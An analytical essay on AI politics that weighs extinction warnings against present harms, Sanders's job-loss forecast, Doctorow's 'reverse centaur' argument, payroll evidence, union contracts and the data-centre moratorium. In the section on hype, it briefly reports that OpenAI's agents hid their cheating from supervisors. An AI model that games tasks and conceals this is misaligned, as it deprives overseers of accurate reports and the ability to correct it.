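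One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. The institute has an interest in the conclusion, so readers should check the argument more carefully, as they should with a company's warning. They can do so because the premises and most of the evidence are public.

The philosophical article *Big bang, low bar* answers Nature's editors differently, by applying the basic risk-management principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to keep discussing extinction, but it doesn't establish how a government should divide its staff between a possible catastrophe and a wrongful arrest that has already happened.

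The two concerns can also support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms may make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. For example, if AI-made propaganda destroys trust in public health officials, a later pandemic could kill many more people. Marcetic's case about the Chinese ship is similar, since an ordinary error by a faulty system might have contributed to a war.

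Some critics go further and say that nobody needs to study superintelligence at all. They see reckless or malicious people as the real danger, and argue that restraining such people would prevent both present harms and extinction. Swoboda and colleagues reply that finding out which human failings matter most may require studying the worst outcomes. They also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough, especially if humanity gets only one chance.

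### Experiments on public concern

If the distraction argument is right, hearing about extinction should make ordinary people worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 British people in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

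One group of participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants in February then rated what AI could cause. Those in May rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be, and those in June gave all three ratings.

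The headlines about extinction did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The results for immediate harms were mixed:

| Effect of extinction headlines on views of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
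| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they corrected for results that would look significant by chance. After this correction, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. It counts against the distraction argument, because people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm. The fall of 0.42 in May supports the argument but narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment.

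In every group in June, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. The headlines about extinction did not change this order. People rated the two kinds of harm about equally serious.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming articles make readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of such coverage, because participants answered soon after reading five headlines. They also measured concern, and participants could give every danger on the list a high rating, while a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose which dangers to discuss.

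### Attention in governments and research

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar view of the experiments. It finds that they are evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction distract individuals from present harms, but leave open how the warnings affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

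The UK's AI Security Institute is the best example for the distraction argument. Phillips cites it to show that serious people outside the companies fear AI, but he also says that it "shifted" from ethical concerns to cyberattacks and catastrophic risks, as we would expect if the argument were right. If its staff now spend their time on hacking and loss of control, they cannot use that time to check whether a welfare system treats claimants fairly. Another public body could do that work, but only if the government funds it.

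International meetings are weaker evidence that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. The British government's 2023 AI safety summit emphasised existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues argue that such meetings naturally deal with global dangers, just as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave local air pollution to others. Their argument is reasonable if national governments are dealing with AI's local harms.

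Luccioni and LaCroix put the contrary case most fully, in November 2026. They compare alarm about AI to a moral panic, in which the press and the authorities treat a person or group as a far greater threat to society than the harm done justifies. In a moral panic, the accusers are usually powerful outsiders and the target is a marginal group. With AI, they argue, executives and investors spread alarm about their own products while asking for huge amounts of capital, subsidised energy and weaker environmental oversight.

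They argue that political conflicts then come to look like engineering problems. Questions about who owns the data, who gets the water and electricity, and who receives the profits become questions about how to align a machine, which only the companies' experts can answer. They think protesters can contribute to this by accident, because attacking "AI" as a single menacing being supports the companies' picture of their technology and hides the people who made the decisions.

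This is a real danger, because a debate about whether a machine will obey its owners can easily leave out whether those owners should have so much power. However, the article offers an interpretation and does not measure how attention shifts. Some of its own examples suggest that present harms were getting plenty of attention. It describes opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues of the 2026 American elections, and mentions halts to construction in several places, strikes, copyright lawsuits, and protests in India, Britain and France.

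Warnings of extinction were also unusually prominent in 2026, so they cannot have silenced these other complaints. Sanders campaigned against both superintelligence and new data centres. The complaints might have been even louder without the warnings, but there is no way to test this.

Experts' worries were also spread across several present and future risks, rather than concentrated on extinction. In a survey reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of risk that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities in AI systems received 21.6%.

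On this evidence, warnings of extinction do not generally make the public care less about present harms, but they can change what a particular agency works on. People who worry about distraction would do better to look at budgets and staff lists than to ask people to stop giving those warnings.

### What would remain without the hype

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, who wrote the book *Why We Fear AI*, think that critics on the left pay too much attention to exaggeration. In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, they point out that calling something hype is a technical claim, meaning that a tool can't do what someone promised it could. But AI is also a series of political projects, and showing that a tool works badly doesn't stop anyone from using it for a political purpose. If all the hype vanished, they write, "hardly any problem would be solved".

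Blix and Glimmer's clearest example is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which uses AI to search social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose opinions the government dislikes. Such a system is bound to pick out some people by mistake, so a critic of hype would say that it doesn't work as advertised. Blix and Glimmer reply that it works very well for a government that wants more deportations and less dissent. If nobody can predict whom the system will accuse, everyone with a visa has a reason to keep quiet.

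They make a similar argument about facial recognition. The police arrest innocent people because the software misidentifies them, and it misidentifies Black people more often than white people. Better software would reduce those errors, but it would also help the police find everyone they were looking for, so it would not satisfy people who object to what the police want to do with those they find.

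Their essay is aimed at people who call AI a con, but the objection also applies to the existential-risk camp. Whether people think the machines are too weak to justify the money or fear they may become too strong to control, they can focus so much on what the machines can do that they forget to ask who is using them and on whom.

The objection is right about systems whose errors suit the people in charge, but it is less convincing when the errors hurt them. The American officers who nearly boarded a Chinese ship did not want a false report about its cargo. Deflating the hype might have led them to trust the chatbot less and check the report.

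A political analysis also cannot replace the technical question of whether people can control AI. A well-intentioned government could still lose control of a system it did not understand. Blix and Glimmer dismiss talk of language models "plotting and scheming", but OpenAI's agents hid their cheating from their supervisors, which a change of owner alone would not have prevented.

Their argument is strongest where a tool is useful to its owner even if it works poorly. They apply it mainly to wages, because an employer can threaten to replace workers with a machine even if it does their jobs worse.

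## AI as a weapon against workers

Left-wing critics agree that employers will use AI against workers, but they disagree about how. Bernie Sanders expects AI to put millions of people out of work by taking over their jobs. Cory Doctorow, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna expect it to do those jobs badly, but think employers will still use it to cut staff and pay.

### The forecast of 97 million lost jobs

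In October 2025 Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee, which deals with labour, predicted that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years. Their report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, predicts that accountants would lose 64% of their jobs, truck drivers 47%, and fast food and counter workers 89%. The staff call this new workforce "artificial labor". They think it differs from earlier machines because it may also take the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into, such as programming jobs that factory workers could have retrained for.

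The staff produced the figure in five steps:

1. They took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from a federal database of job descriptions.
2. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether each task could be automated within ten years: not at all, with a person involved, partly or fully.
3. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplementary ones.
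4. They turned the score into the percentage of workers who would lose their jobs, and multiplied it by the number employed in 2023.
5. They added up the losses across all occupations.

An invented example shows what this does. A café worker has three core tasks: taking orders (which a machine can do fully, so it scores 1), making drinks (partly, 0.5) and calming angry customers (not at all, 0). Counting stock is a supplementary task and scores 1. The occupation's score is then:

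(2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ 7 ≈ 57%

If a million people do this job, the method predicts that 570,000 of them will lose it. But a café with only one person behind the counter can't cut that job, because it still needs somebody to finish the drinks and deal with complaints.

In *You Talked to Workers for This Labor Research... Right?* (2025), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender and Hanna object that a share of tasks is not a share of jobs, especially where somebody has to be present and responsible. Their guest, researcher Sophie Song, asks why the staff consulted a chatbot about truck driving when drivers have a large union that would gladly have talked to them.

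Scherer objects mainly to the use of a language model, which he thinks nobody should use to make public policy. He takes the episode as a sign that even the industry's opponents now believe its claims. Bender calls the report criti-hype for the same reason. GPT-4.1's ratings are only opinions about the future, but the report's worse mistake is how it gets from tasks to jobs. Even if human experts had rated every task perfectly, the staff would still have got the wrong number of lost jobs.

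The staff admitted that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called their result one potential future, but they put "Nearly 100 Million" in the title.

Economists and business groups attacked the forecast from the other side. Rinehart (2025), of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that an earlier change of method had cut estimates of the share of jobs at risk from 47% to 9%. He also compared the 100 million losses with the 480 to 720 million times Americans would leave or lose a job over ten years anyway. Hanna rightly rejects this comparison. In most of those cases, the worker moves to another job or somebody else fills the old one, whereas Sanders's staff were predicting that jobs would disappear for good.

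The Lexington Institute's *Senator Sanders’ Doom Campaign on AI and Jobs* finds "no real-world evidence" for the forecast and accuses Sanders of using fear to promote socialism. ITIF's *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025), which defends AI as the best hope for higher wages, makes a more interesting argument. It accepts that technology has not directly created more jobs than it eliminated in any decade since 1850. But it argues that mass unemployment did not become permanent because goods became cheaper and people spent the savings on other things, which created new jobs. This is a good reply to a forecast that counts only lost jobs, but it doesn't settle whether AI could also do the new jobs, which no earlier machine could.

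In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, an article for Fox News, Sanders also relies on what the companies say they want. He quotes OpenAI's charter, which aims at systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and asks why any business would hire people if machines could cut its labour costs by 80% to 90%. The companies' statements are good evidence of what they are trying to build, but not of whether they will succeed. Disconnect, in a critique first published in The Nation, complains that Sanders bases his policy on the industry's exaggerations even though employers often use AI only as an excuse for layoffs.

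### The reverse centaur

In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Doctorow tries to explain why some people love working with AI and others find it miserable. He borrows two terms from the study of automation. A centaur is a person assisted by a machine, like a human head on a strong body. A reverse centaur is a person who assists a machine, doing what it can't do at the speed it sets.

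He gives himself as an example of a centaur. He wanted to quote something he had heard on a podcast but had forgotten which one, so he used an AI program on his laptop to transcribe 30 hours of recordings. He searched the text, found the passage and checked it against the audio. Nobody had told him to use the program, and he could have stopped if it didn't help.

Doctorow's example of a reverse centaur is a freelance writer whose summer reading list, published by Hearst in 2025, recommended books that a chatbot had invented. The writer had produced nearly all of a 64-page supplement by himself. A journalist who once worked on similar lists recalled that three interns used to write them, with help from an experienced editor and a fact-checking department. In Doctorow's view, the freelancer's real job was to approve the chatbot's work too quickly to check it and then take the blame, which makes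 him an "accountability sink".

Doctorow argues in Pluralistic's *AI can't do your job* (2025) that a salesman can convince your boss to replace you with an AI that can't do your job. Willison quotes his account of the sales pitch, in which the boss sacks a worker, keeps half of the salary and gives the other half to the AI company. Doctorow uses a hospital as an example in a talk that Miessler quotes in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*. The hospital saves $20 million a year by sacking most of its radiologists, then pays $10 million of that to the AI company and keeps the rest. The remaining radiologists check the AI's readings and answer for its mistakes.

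Hanna told GeekWire that AI won't take your job, but it "will likely make your job shittier". Hagen Blix sees AI as a means of pushing wages down, partly by turning skilled work into work that an employer can treat as unskilled. A translator who used to translate contracts may now be given a machine's draft to correct. This weakens the translator's claim to be paid for a skill, and the rate per word may be lower even if finding the errors takes nearly as long as translating.

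Doctorow (2026) concludes that critics should stop arguing about AI's abilities. In *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, he calls worrying about whether AI can do your job a blind alley and says it matters much more whom a machine works for and whom it works on. Brian Merchant similarly told the Carnegie Endowment that throughout 200 years of automation, the question has been what management can do with a technology rather than how powerful it is.

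### AI-washing

AI-washing means blaming AI for layoffs that a company would have made anyway. If a company says it is sacking 5,000 people because sales are weak, investors may sell its shares, but if it says AI now does their work, the same layoffs sound like progress. Scherer thinks many, perhaps most, of the companies that blame AI had hired too many people during the pandemic or were trying to recover from a fall in their share price. Even Sam Altman, who would benefit if people believed the companies, has said that AI-washing happens.

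The Globe and Mail cites a study that attributed fewer than 5% of one year's American layoffs to AI, and reports that Amazon described its own cuts as a reversal of excessive hiring in the pandemic. Yet Amazon's chief executive had also told staff to expect a smaller corporate workforce as AI made the company more efficient. Sanders's staff listed Amazon's 27,000 layoffs since 2022 beside that statement. This doesn't show that AI caused the layoffs, since many of them came before AI could have done much of those employees' work.

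Song suggests another explanation, that AI causes layoffs without replacing workers. She says Amazon is spending enormous sums on AI infrastructure, and cutting staff is an easy way to keep its accounts looking healthy. If she is right, Amazon could truthfully attribute the layoffs to AI, but only because it needed the money from wages to buy chips.

Sanders's staff propose a law requiring companies to report layoffs caused by automation. This could help even people who distrust his forecast, because executives might hesitate to use automation as an excuse in an official filing. The law would have to distinguish jobs that AI now does from jobs cut to pay for AI.

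### When a bad machine can still harm workers

Doctorow's theory seems to contradict itself. If AI can't do the job, a company that replaces its staff with AI will do worse work and lose customers to rivals that kept their staff. It should then have to hire people again. So either AI works well enough to replace workers, as Sanders says, or workers have little to fear.

This objection leaves out threats, which can lower wages before anybody loses a job. An employer might demand a 5% pay cut from a worker who earns $50,000, which would cost her $2,500 a year. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the employer will replace her with a chatbot if she refuses, and losing the job would cost her about $20,000 before she found another. The expected cost of refusing is therefore $4,000, so she accepts the cut. The threat works even if the chatbot can't do her job, as long as she believes her employer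 might try it.

The threat to replace workers with AI weakens if employers never carry it out. Once a worker thinks the chance of being replaced is below 12.5%, she does better to refuse lower pay. To keep using the threat, employers need to point to some real replacements, or at least to well-publicised layoffs that look like them. Such AI-washing can therefore lower the pay of people who still have jobs.

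A worse product can also be more profitable. In the next example, which is invented, a company replaces eight of its ten customer service staff, each paid $50,000 a year, with a chatbot that gives worse answers. The figures are in thousands of dollars a year.

| | Ten staff | Chatbot and two staff; customers mostly stay | Chatbot and two staff; many customers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 500 | 100 | 100 |
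| Chatbot | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Profit lost through worse service | 0 | 50 | 400 |
| **Total cost** | **500** | **300** | **650** |

If most customers stay, the company gains $200,000 a year from a machine that does the job badly. Customers are likely to stay if they have nowhere else to go, as with a local electricity supplier, or can't judge the service until they need it, as with insurance. They are also likely to stay if the harm falls on somebody else. If customers can easily see the difference and leave, replacing the staff is a mistake that the company will probably reverse.

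Workers can end up worse off even when a company reverses its layoffs. Scherer notes that some companies quietly rehired the people they had supposedly replaced, or gave the work to gig workers. If the company in the example brought its eight people back as contractors at $35,000 each, it would cut their total pay from $400,000 to $280,000, even though the chatbot had failed.

Doctorow's theory is therefore coherent only where threats are credible, customers are captive or managers can pass the harm to someone else. It can't explain a large and lasting fall in employment across competitive industries, because that would require machines that do the work acceptably. The theory also doesn't depend on the slogan that AI can't do your job. Employers can threaten workers more credibly with a machine that does half the job well than with one that does nothing well, and the programmers who doubled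 their output with AI show that it can already do a good part of some jobs. Miessler thinks the slogan is also bad advice, since people who believe that AI will go away have no reason to prepare for it.

### What payroll records show

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied the records of ADP, which handles payrolls for American firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

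| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| All workers aged 22–25 | about −2% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |

They found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of young people in exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service, was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as young people's employment in less exposed occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. The 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If a graduate who would once have become a programmer now works in a hospital, the gap widens because one group shrinks and the other grows, but nobody is unemployed.

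The exposure ratings came from the same OpenAI study that Sanders's staff built on, and were produced partly by GPT-4. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used them far more cautiously than the staff did. They used the ratings only to choose which jobs to compare, then checked payroll records to see what had happened in those jobs.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Both findings support a limited version of Sanders's case, in which AI takes over some of the simpler tasks that companies used to give beginners. They fit AI-washing less well, because a company that doesn't advertise a post has no layoffs to blame on AI. Managers who overestimated AI might also stop hiring, but the gap has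 kept widening for more than three years, and many of them would have noticed their mistake by now.

The study also found that employers had adjusted the number of employees rather than their base pay. This counts against Blix's prediction of falling wages, though less than it seems to. The sample includes only full-time employees, so it would miss a freelance translator or a clerk who came back as a gig worker. Base pay also wouldn't show whether employees were doing the work of two people for the same salary.

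Other economists doubt that AI caused the gap. A paper published by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2026) calls the diagnosis flawed, in response to an earlier version of the study that had found a 16% decline. One rival explanation is that higher interest rates hit the same occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap widened long after interest rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs. But they admit that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. They call their findings early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

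The DG Trésor, part of the French finance ministry, thinks it is too early to determine AI's overall effect on employment, but says the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and information technology.

Canadian studies give Sanders less support. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Growth was weaker for young people, but also for people without a degree, who are less likely to do the office work that language models can do. Mehdi and Frenette also warn that AI's effect is hard to separate from other labour market trends, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. *The Weakest Link*, a CSLS report on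 Canada's youth labour market, attributes part of the slump to the slowing economy.

The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more difficulty finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, while people in both groups continued to lose or leave jobs at about the same rate. As in the United States, the trouble was in hiring. But the Bank measured the change from 2019, so part of it may have happened before ChatGPT was released.

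These studies show that the mass replacement Sanders fears had not begun by 2026, though none of them refutes a forecast for 2035. They provide little evidence about the pressure on workers that Doctorow describes, because payrolls don't show whether workers are threatened, made to work faster or blamed for a machine's errors. To prove that part of their case, critics need surveys of workers and studies of freelance rates.

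In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms, 31% of those using generative AI had already seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Over the next three years, firms expected larger gains and a moderate fall in employment, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If firms produce more with fewer workers and charge the same prices, the gains go to shareholders or the remaining staff, depending largely on the workers' bargaining power.

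### What strikes and contracts secured

Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, and the use of AI was one of the main disputes. The writers' strike lasted from May to September, and the actors' from July to November.

Under the writers' contract, AI could not count as a writer, and text it produced could not count as source material. The second rule protected writers' pay, because a screenwriter earns more for an original script than for rewriting or adapting somebody else's. Without it, a studio could have had a chatbot produce a poor draft and then paid a writer the lower rate to rewrite it, making the writer a reverse centaur. The contract also barred studios from forcing writers to use AI and required them to tell writers if any material they were given was AI-generated.

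The actors' contract covered digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's face, body or voice. Studios generally had to get a performer's consent to make and use a replica, and had to pay for it. If they wanted to use a wholly artificial performer in place of a human, they had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

Doctorow told Lacy in the Red Pepper interview *Cory Doctorow* that collective bargaining is the only thing that has ever "stopped AI in its tracks" in the creative sector. He prefers it to copyright lawsuits because, he says, 40 years of stronger copyright have enriched media companies and made artists poorer. He is right that the writers' and actors' union contracts were important, but they did not stop AI. They gave the unions control over how it affected their members' pay and credit. Writers could still use AI if the studio agreed, and studios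 could still make replicas of actors who consented.

Other unions have negotiated similar protections. Dockworkers on both American coasts have contracts that limit job losses from automation, according to Senate HELP Committee minority staff. Performers in commercials won limits on the use of their work to train AI. Video game testers at ZeniMax, which Microsoft owns, secured a commitment that AI would support their work without harming them.

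Such clauses are useful whether or not AI can do the workers' jobs. If it can, they slow down replacement or make the employer pay for it, and if it can't, they stop the employer from using it as an excuse to pay less. So Bender, Hanna and Song liked most of the policies in the Senate report whose forecast they ridiculed. Its proposals include a 32-hour week without loss of pay, giving workers 20% of the shares in large companies and letting them elect 45% of the directors.

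But few workers have union contracts. Sanders's staff put union membership at 9% of American workers in 2024, down from more than 34% in 1945. Most of the young programmers and call-centre workers in the payroll study have no union, and a union contract does little for people who are never hired.

### The unions' political programme

Unions have therefore asked for laws as well. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, launched a national programme on AI. It called for stronger bargaining rights, limits on surveillance and automated management, protection of creative work, better training and a say for workers in how companies develop the technology.

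California's unions supported the "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7. It would have made employers tell workers when they used software to help decide matters such as hiring, pay or discipline, and forbidden them to rely on software alone to discipline or sack anyone. The legislature passed the bill in September 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He agreed that employers could misuse such systems, but thought the bill too broad because its notice requirements would also cover harmless tools. Business groups had opposed it for similar reasons and because of the cost.

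The bill did not depend on any forecast about AI. A program that ranks warehouse workers by speed can get somebody sacked unfairly even if its design is decades old. The bill is therefore easier to defend than a tax on robots, which would require officials to decide what counts as a robot and which jobs it had replaced.

At a press conference in 2026, the leaders of several large unions joined Sanders to warn about AI. In *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, Shapero quotes Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, who called the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous". Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers compared AI to NAFTA, the 1990s trade agreement that many Americans blame for the loss of factory jobs. He said politicians and employers had promised shared prosperity then too.

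Fain used both versions of the labour argument. He spoke of "killing millions of jobs in the name of AI", as Sanders does, and then said that workers "will not be made an adjunct to the tool of AI", which is close to Doctorow's definition of a reverse centaur. Union leaders can combine the two more easily than writers, because they must represent members who may lose their jobs and members whose jobs may get worse.

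### Data centres and extinction

Unions disagree more sharply about data centres. Construction unions have generally welcomed them, because each large site needs electricians, pipefitters and labourers for months or years. Their members move from one project to the next, so they would lose work immediately if building stopped. Teachers, office workers and actors get few of those jobs, and some of them may lose work to the AI that the sites run. New data centres may also raise their electricity bills.

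The AFL-CIO represents people on both sides, which may be why the union leaders Shapero quotes supported Sanders's warnings about jobs but did not endorse his proposed halt to new data centres. A compromise might allow construction if companies use union labour and pay for their own power supply, though this would satisfy electricians more than it would satisfy people who fear AI.

The unions say far less about extinction. Sanders ended his Fox News article with the danger that machines could escape human control, but none of the union leaders in Shapero's report mentioned it. They spoke about jobs and dignity, and the teachers' unions also spoke about a humanoid robot that Melania Trump had presented as a possible future teacher. Union members elect their leaders to protect pay and conditions, and their usual weapon, the strike, works against employers who need their labour, so the leaders'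 silence about extinction doesn't show that they reject the fear.

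## How populist opposition to AI has been received

AI populism sets ordinary people against a small group of AI owners, and it has supporters on the left and the right. It depends on agreement about who is to blame. Union leaders who don't mention extinction can still campaign with Bernie Sanders because they blame the same companies he does. Populists don't have to settle whether AI is dangerously powerful or badly overrated, since in either case they object to a few very rich people making the decisions.

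### Greg Casar's programme

Greg Casar wants Democrats to run against the AI industry. Common Dreams reported that in September he compared its leaders to the "robber barons" of the Gilded Age and said Americans had eventually fought back. NOTUS's *The Top House Progressive Says Democrats Need a New Economic Message* quotes him accusing Donald Trump of "targeting the wrong villains", such as immigrants. Casar believes populists from progressive and conservative districts are building a new consensus in the party.

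Some of Casar's proposals make sense however capable AI turns out to be. One bill would stop companies from using people's personal data to set individual prices or wages. If an airline's software infers that a woman's father is ill and charges her $420 for a seat that costs others $300, she pays an extra $120 whether or not the software understands anything. According to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*, Casar has said that Delta Air Lines already uses such technology, but the airline disputes that it sets prices with personal data.

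In August, Rep. Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. It would tax large AI companies to fund a Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs to make up for layoffs. According to Casar's office, the tax rate would rise with unemployment, so it would stay low if AI destroyed few jobs. But unemployment can rise for other reasons. If the AI boom collapsed and caused a recession, the tax rate would rise just as the companies paying it were running out of money.

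Casar prefers this plan to the one he hears from Silicon Valley, a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). He objects to accepting 10% or 20% unemployment so that a few owners can become "super rich", not to the payment itself.

### The data-centre moratorium

The best-known populist proposal is the halt to new data centres that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as any site above 20 megawatts that has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI equipment. Twenty megawatts is roughly what 17,000 American homes use on average. A typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI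 data center moratorium*, so the bill would also cover much smaller sites.

Companies could neither build new sites nor upgrade old ones until Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- government policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the companies' wealth;
- new data centres don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
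- affected communities can approve or reject them;
- new data centres receive no subsidies and create union jobs.

The bill would slow AI down by limiting its supply of computing power, but would not stop it, because companies could still train new models in existing data centres.

Some of the bill's conditions would be very hard to meet. A law can make a company pay for its own electricity, but it can't ensure that a huge data center does no harm at all to the environment. Sanders calls the bill "a reasonable pause", yet anyone who read its conditions literally could keep the pause going indefinitely. Congress could still end it at any time by passing a law with weaker conditions.

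People with very different fears can support the bill, but their reasons would expire at different times.

| Fear | How a halt would help | When this reason would no longer apply |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | Companies get less computing power for training | When people can control AI reliably |
| The bubble bursts | Companies stop adding to their debts | After a crash, or once the debts look safe |
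| AI takes jobs | Congress has time to protect workers | When the protections are in force |
| Bills and pollution rise | Nobody builds a new site nearby | When companies pay for clean power |

After a crash, supporters who worried mainly about debt might want building to resume, while those who feared losing control of AI would want to keep the halt.

The sponsors have described the bill differently to different audiences. In March, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office listed "the future of humanity" among the things AI products must not threaten. In June, Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version with nine Democratic co-sponsors, and her office's announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability". She also spoke of the "existential harm AI poses to our society", but her examples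 were surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills.

Most lawmakers in both parties rejected a halt, Daly reports. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, agreed with Trump's interior secretary that it would be a "surrender flag" to China. The bill partly addresses this concern by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which would keep companies from moving American chips there. But China makes some of its own chips, and the bill could not stop it from using them.

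Even some of Sanders's allies want something milder. Representative Ro Khanna, a progressive whose district is in Silicon Valley, appeared with him at Stanford University in February and shared his worries about the power of tech billionaires. But Gambino reports in *Slow this thing down* that Khanna opposes a moratorium and wants to "steer" AI instead, by letting data centres grow if they use renewable energy and little water.

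The federal bill has not passed and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Moratoriums have had much more success locally. Sanders's office said that by March more than 100 communities had adopted their own and 12 states were considering statewide ones. Trump also responded to the pressure. That month he invited the largest technology companies to the White House, where they promised to build or buy new power supplies for their data centres. He said the companies needed "some PR help" because people expected data centres to raise their bills.

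### Local objections and water

Critics suspect that much of this opposition is less principled than it sounds. In *The left need sharper AI politics*, Douthat says left-wing talk about AI contains "a strong dose of NIMBY environmentalism". NIMBY ("not in my back yard") describes people who object to a project only because it is near them. Residents who block a data centre only move the harm if the company then builds it in the next county.

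Residents can reply that they would have to live with the noise and the higher bills, and that a community's right to refuse is itself a principle. The criticism also does not apply to a national halt, because companies would have no other county to move to. It applies better to what the legislation would allow afterwards, when each community could veto a data centre. Wealthy towns with lawyers would probably refuse, and companies would build in poorer places that needed the tax revenue.

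Claims about water are especially disputed because people compare the same amount of water with different totals. Suppose a data centre evaporates a million litres a day for cooling. In a town of 10,000 people who each use 300 litres a day, it would increase demand by a third, which could be serious in a dry summer. A thousand such data centres would use a billion litres a day, but that is less than 0.1% of the fresh water that the United States takes from its rivers, lakes and wells. The town's residents would therefore be right to worry about their supply, even though a national campaigner would be wrong to say that AI was draining the country.

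Sealed cooling systems can reduce water use, but they often need more electricity, so saving water can raise electricity bills. The moratorium bill would require the Energy Department to publish each AI data centre's water and electricity use every three months. This requirement would be useful even to people who oppose a halt, because both sides could then argue from measurements of particular sites.

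### Common ground with Steve Bannon

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, attacks tech billionaires as "broligarchs" and warns that AI will take people's jobs. In May 2026, he and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter from the group Humans First, urging the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI systems before their release. Sanders's moratorium bill makes approval before release a condition for lifting the halt, so he and Bannon agree on this policy as well as on blaming tech billionaires.

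Casar and Bannon disagree about who should hold power over the AI industry. According to Straight Arrow News, Casar wants Congress to pass limits and fund regulators to enforce them, while Bannon wants the president to confront the industry directly. A president who could approve or block every new model might approve those of his donors and hold up one that gave unflattering answers about him. An independent agency with published rules, whose decisions companies could challenge in court, would be harder to misuse.

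The best evidence that such cross-party alliances can work is a 2025 Senate vote on Senator Ted Cruz's proposal to stop states from passing their own AI laws. Senators from both parties voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill.

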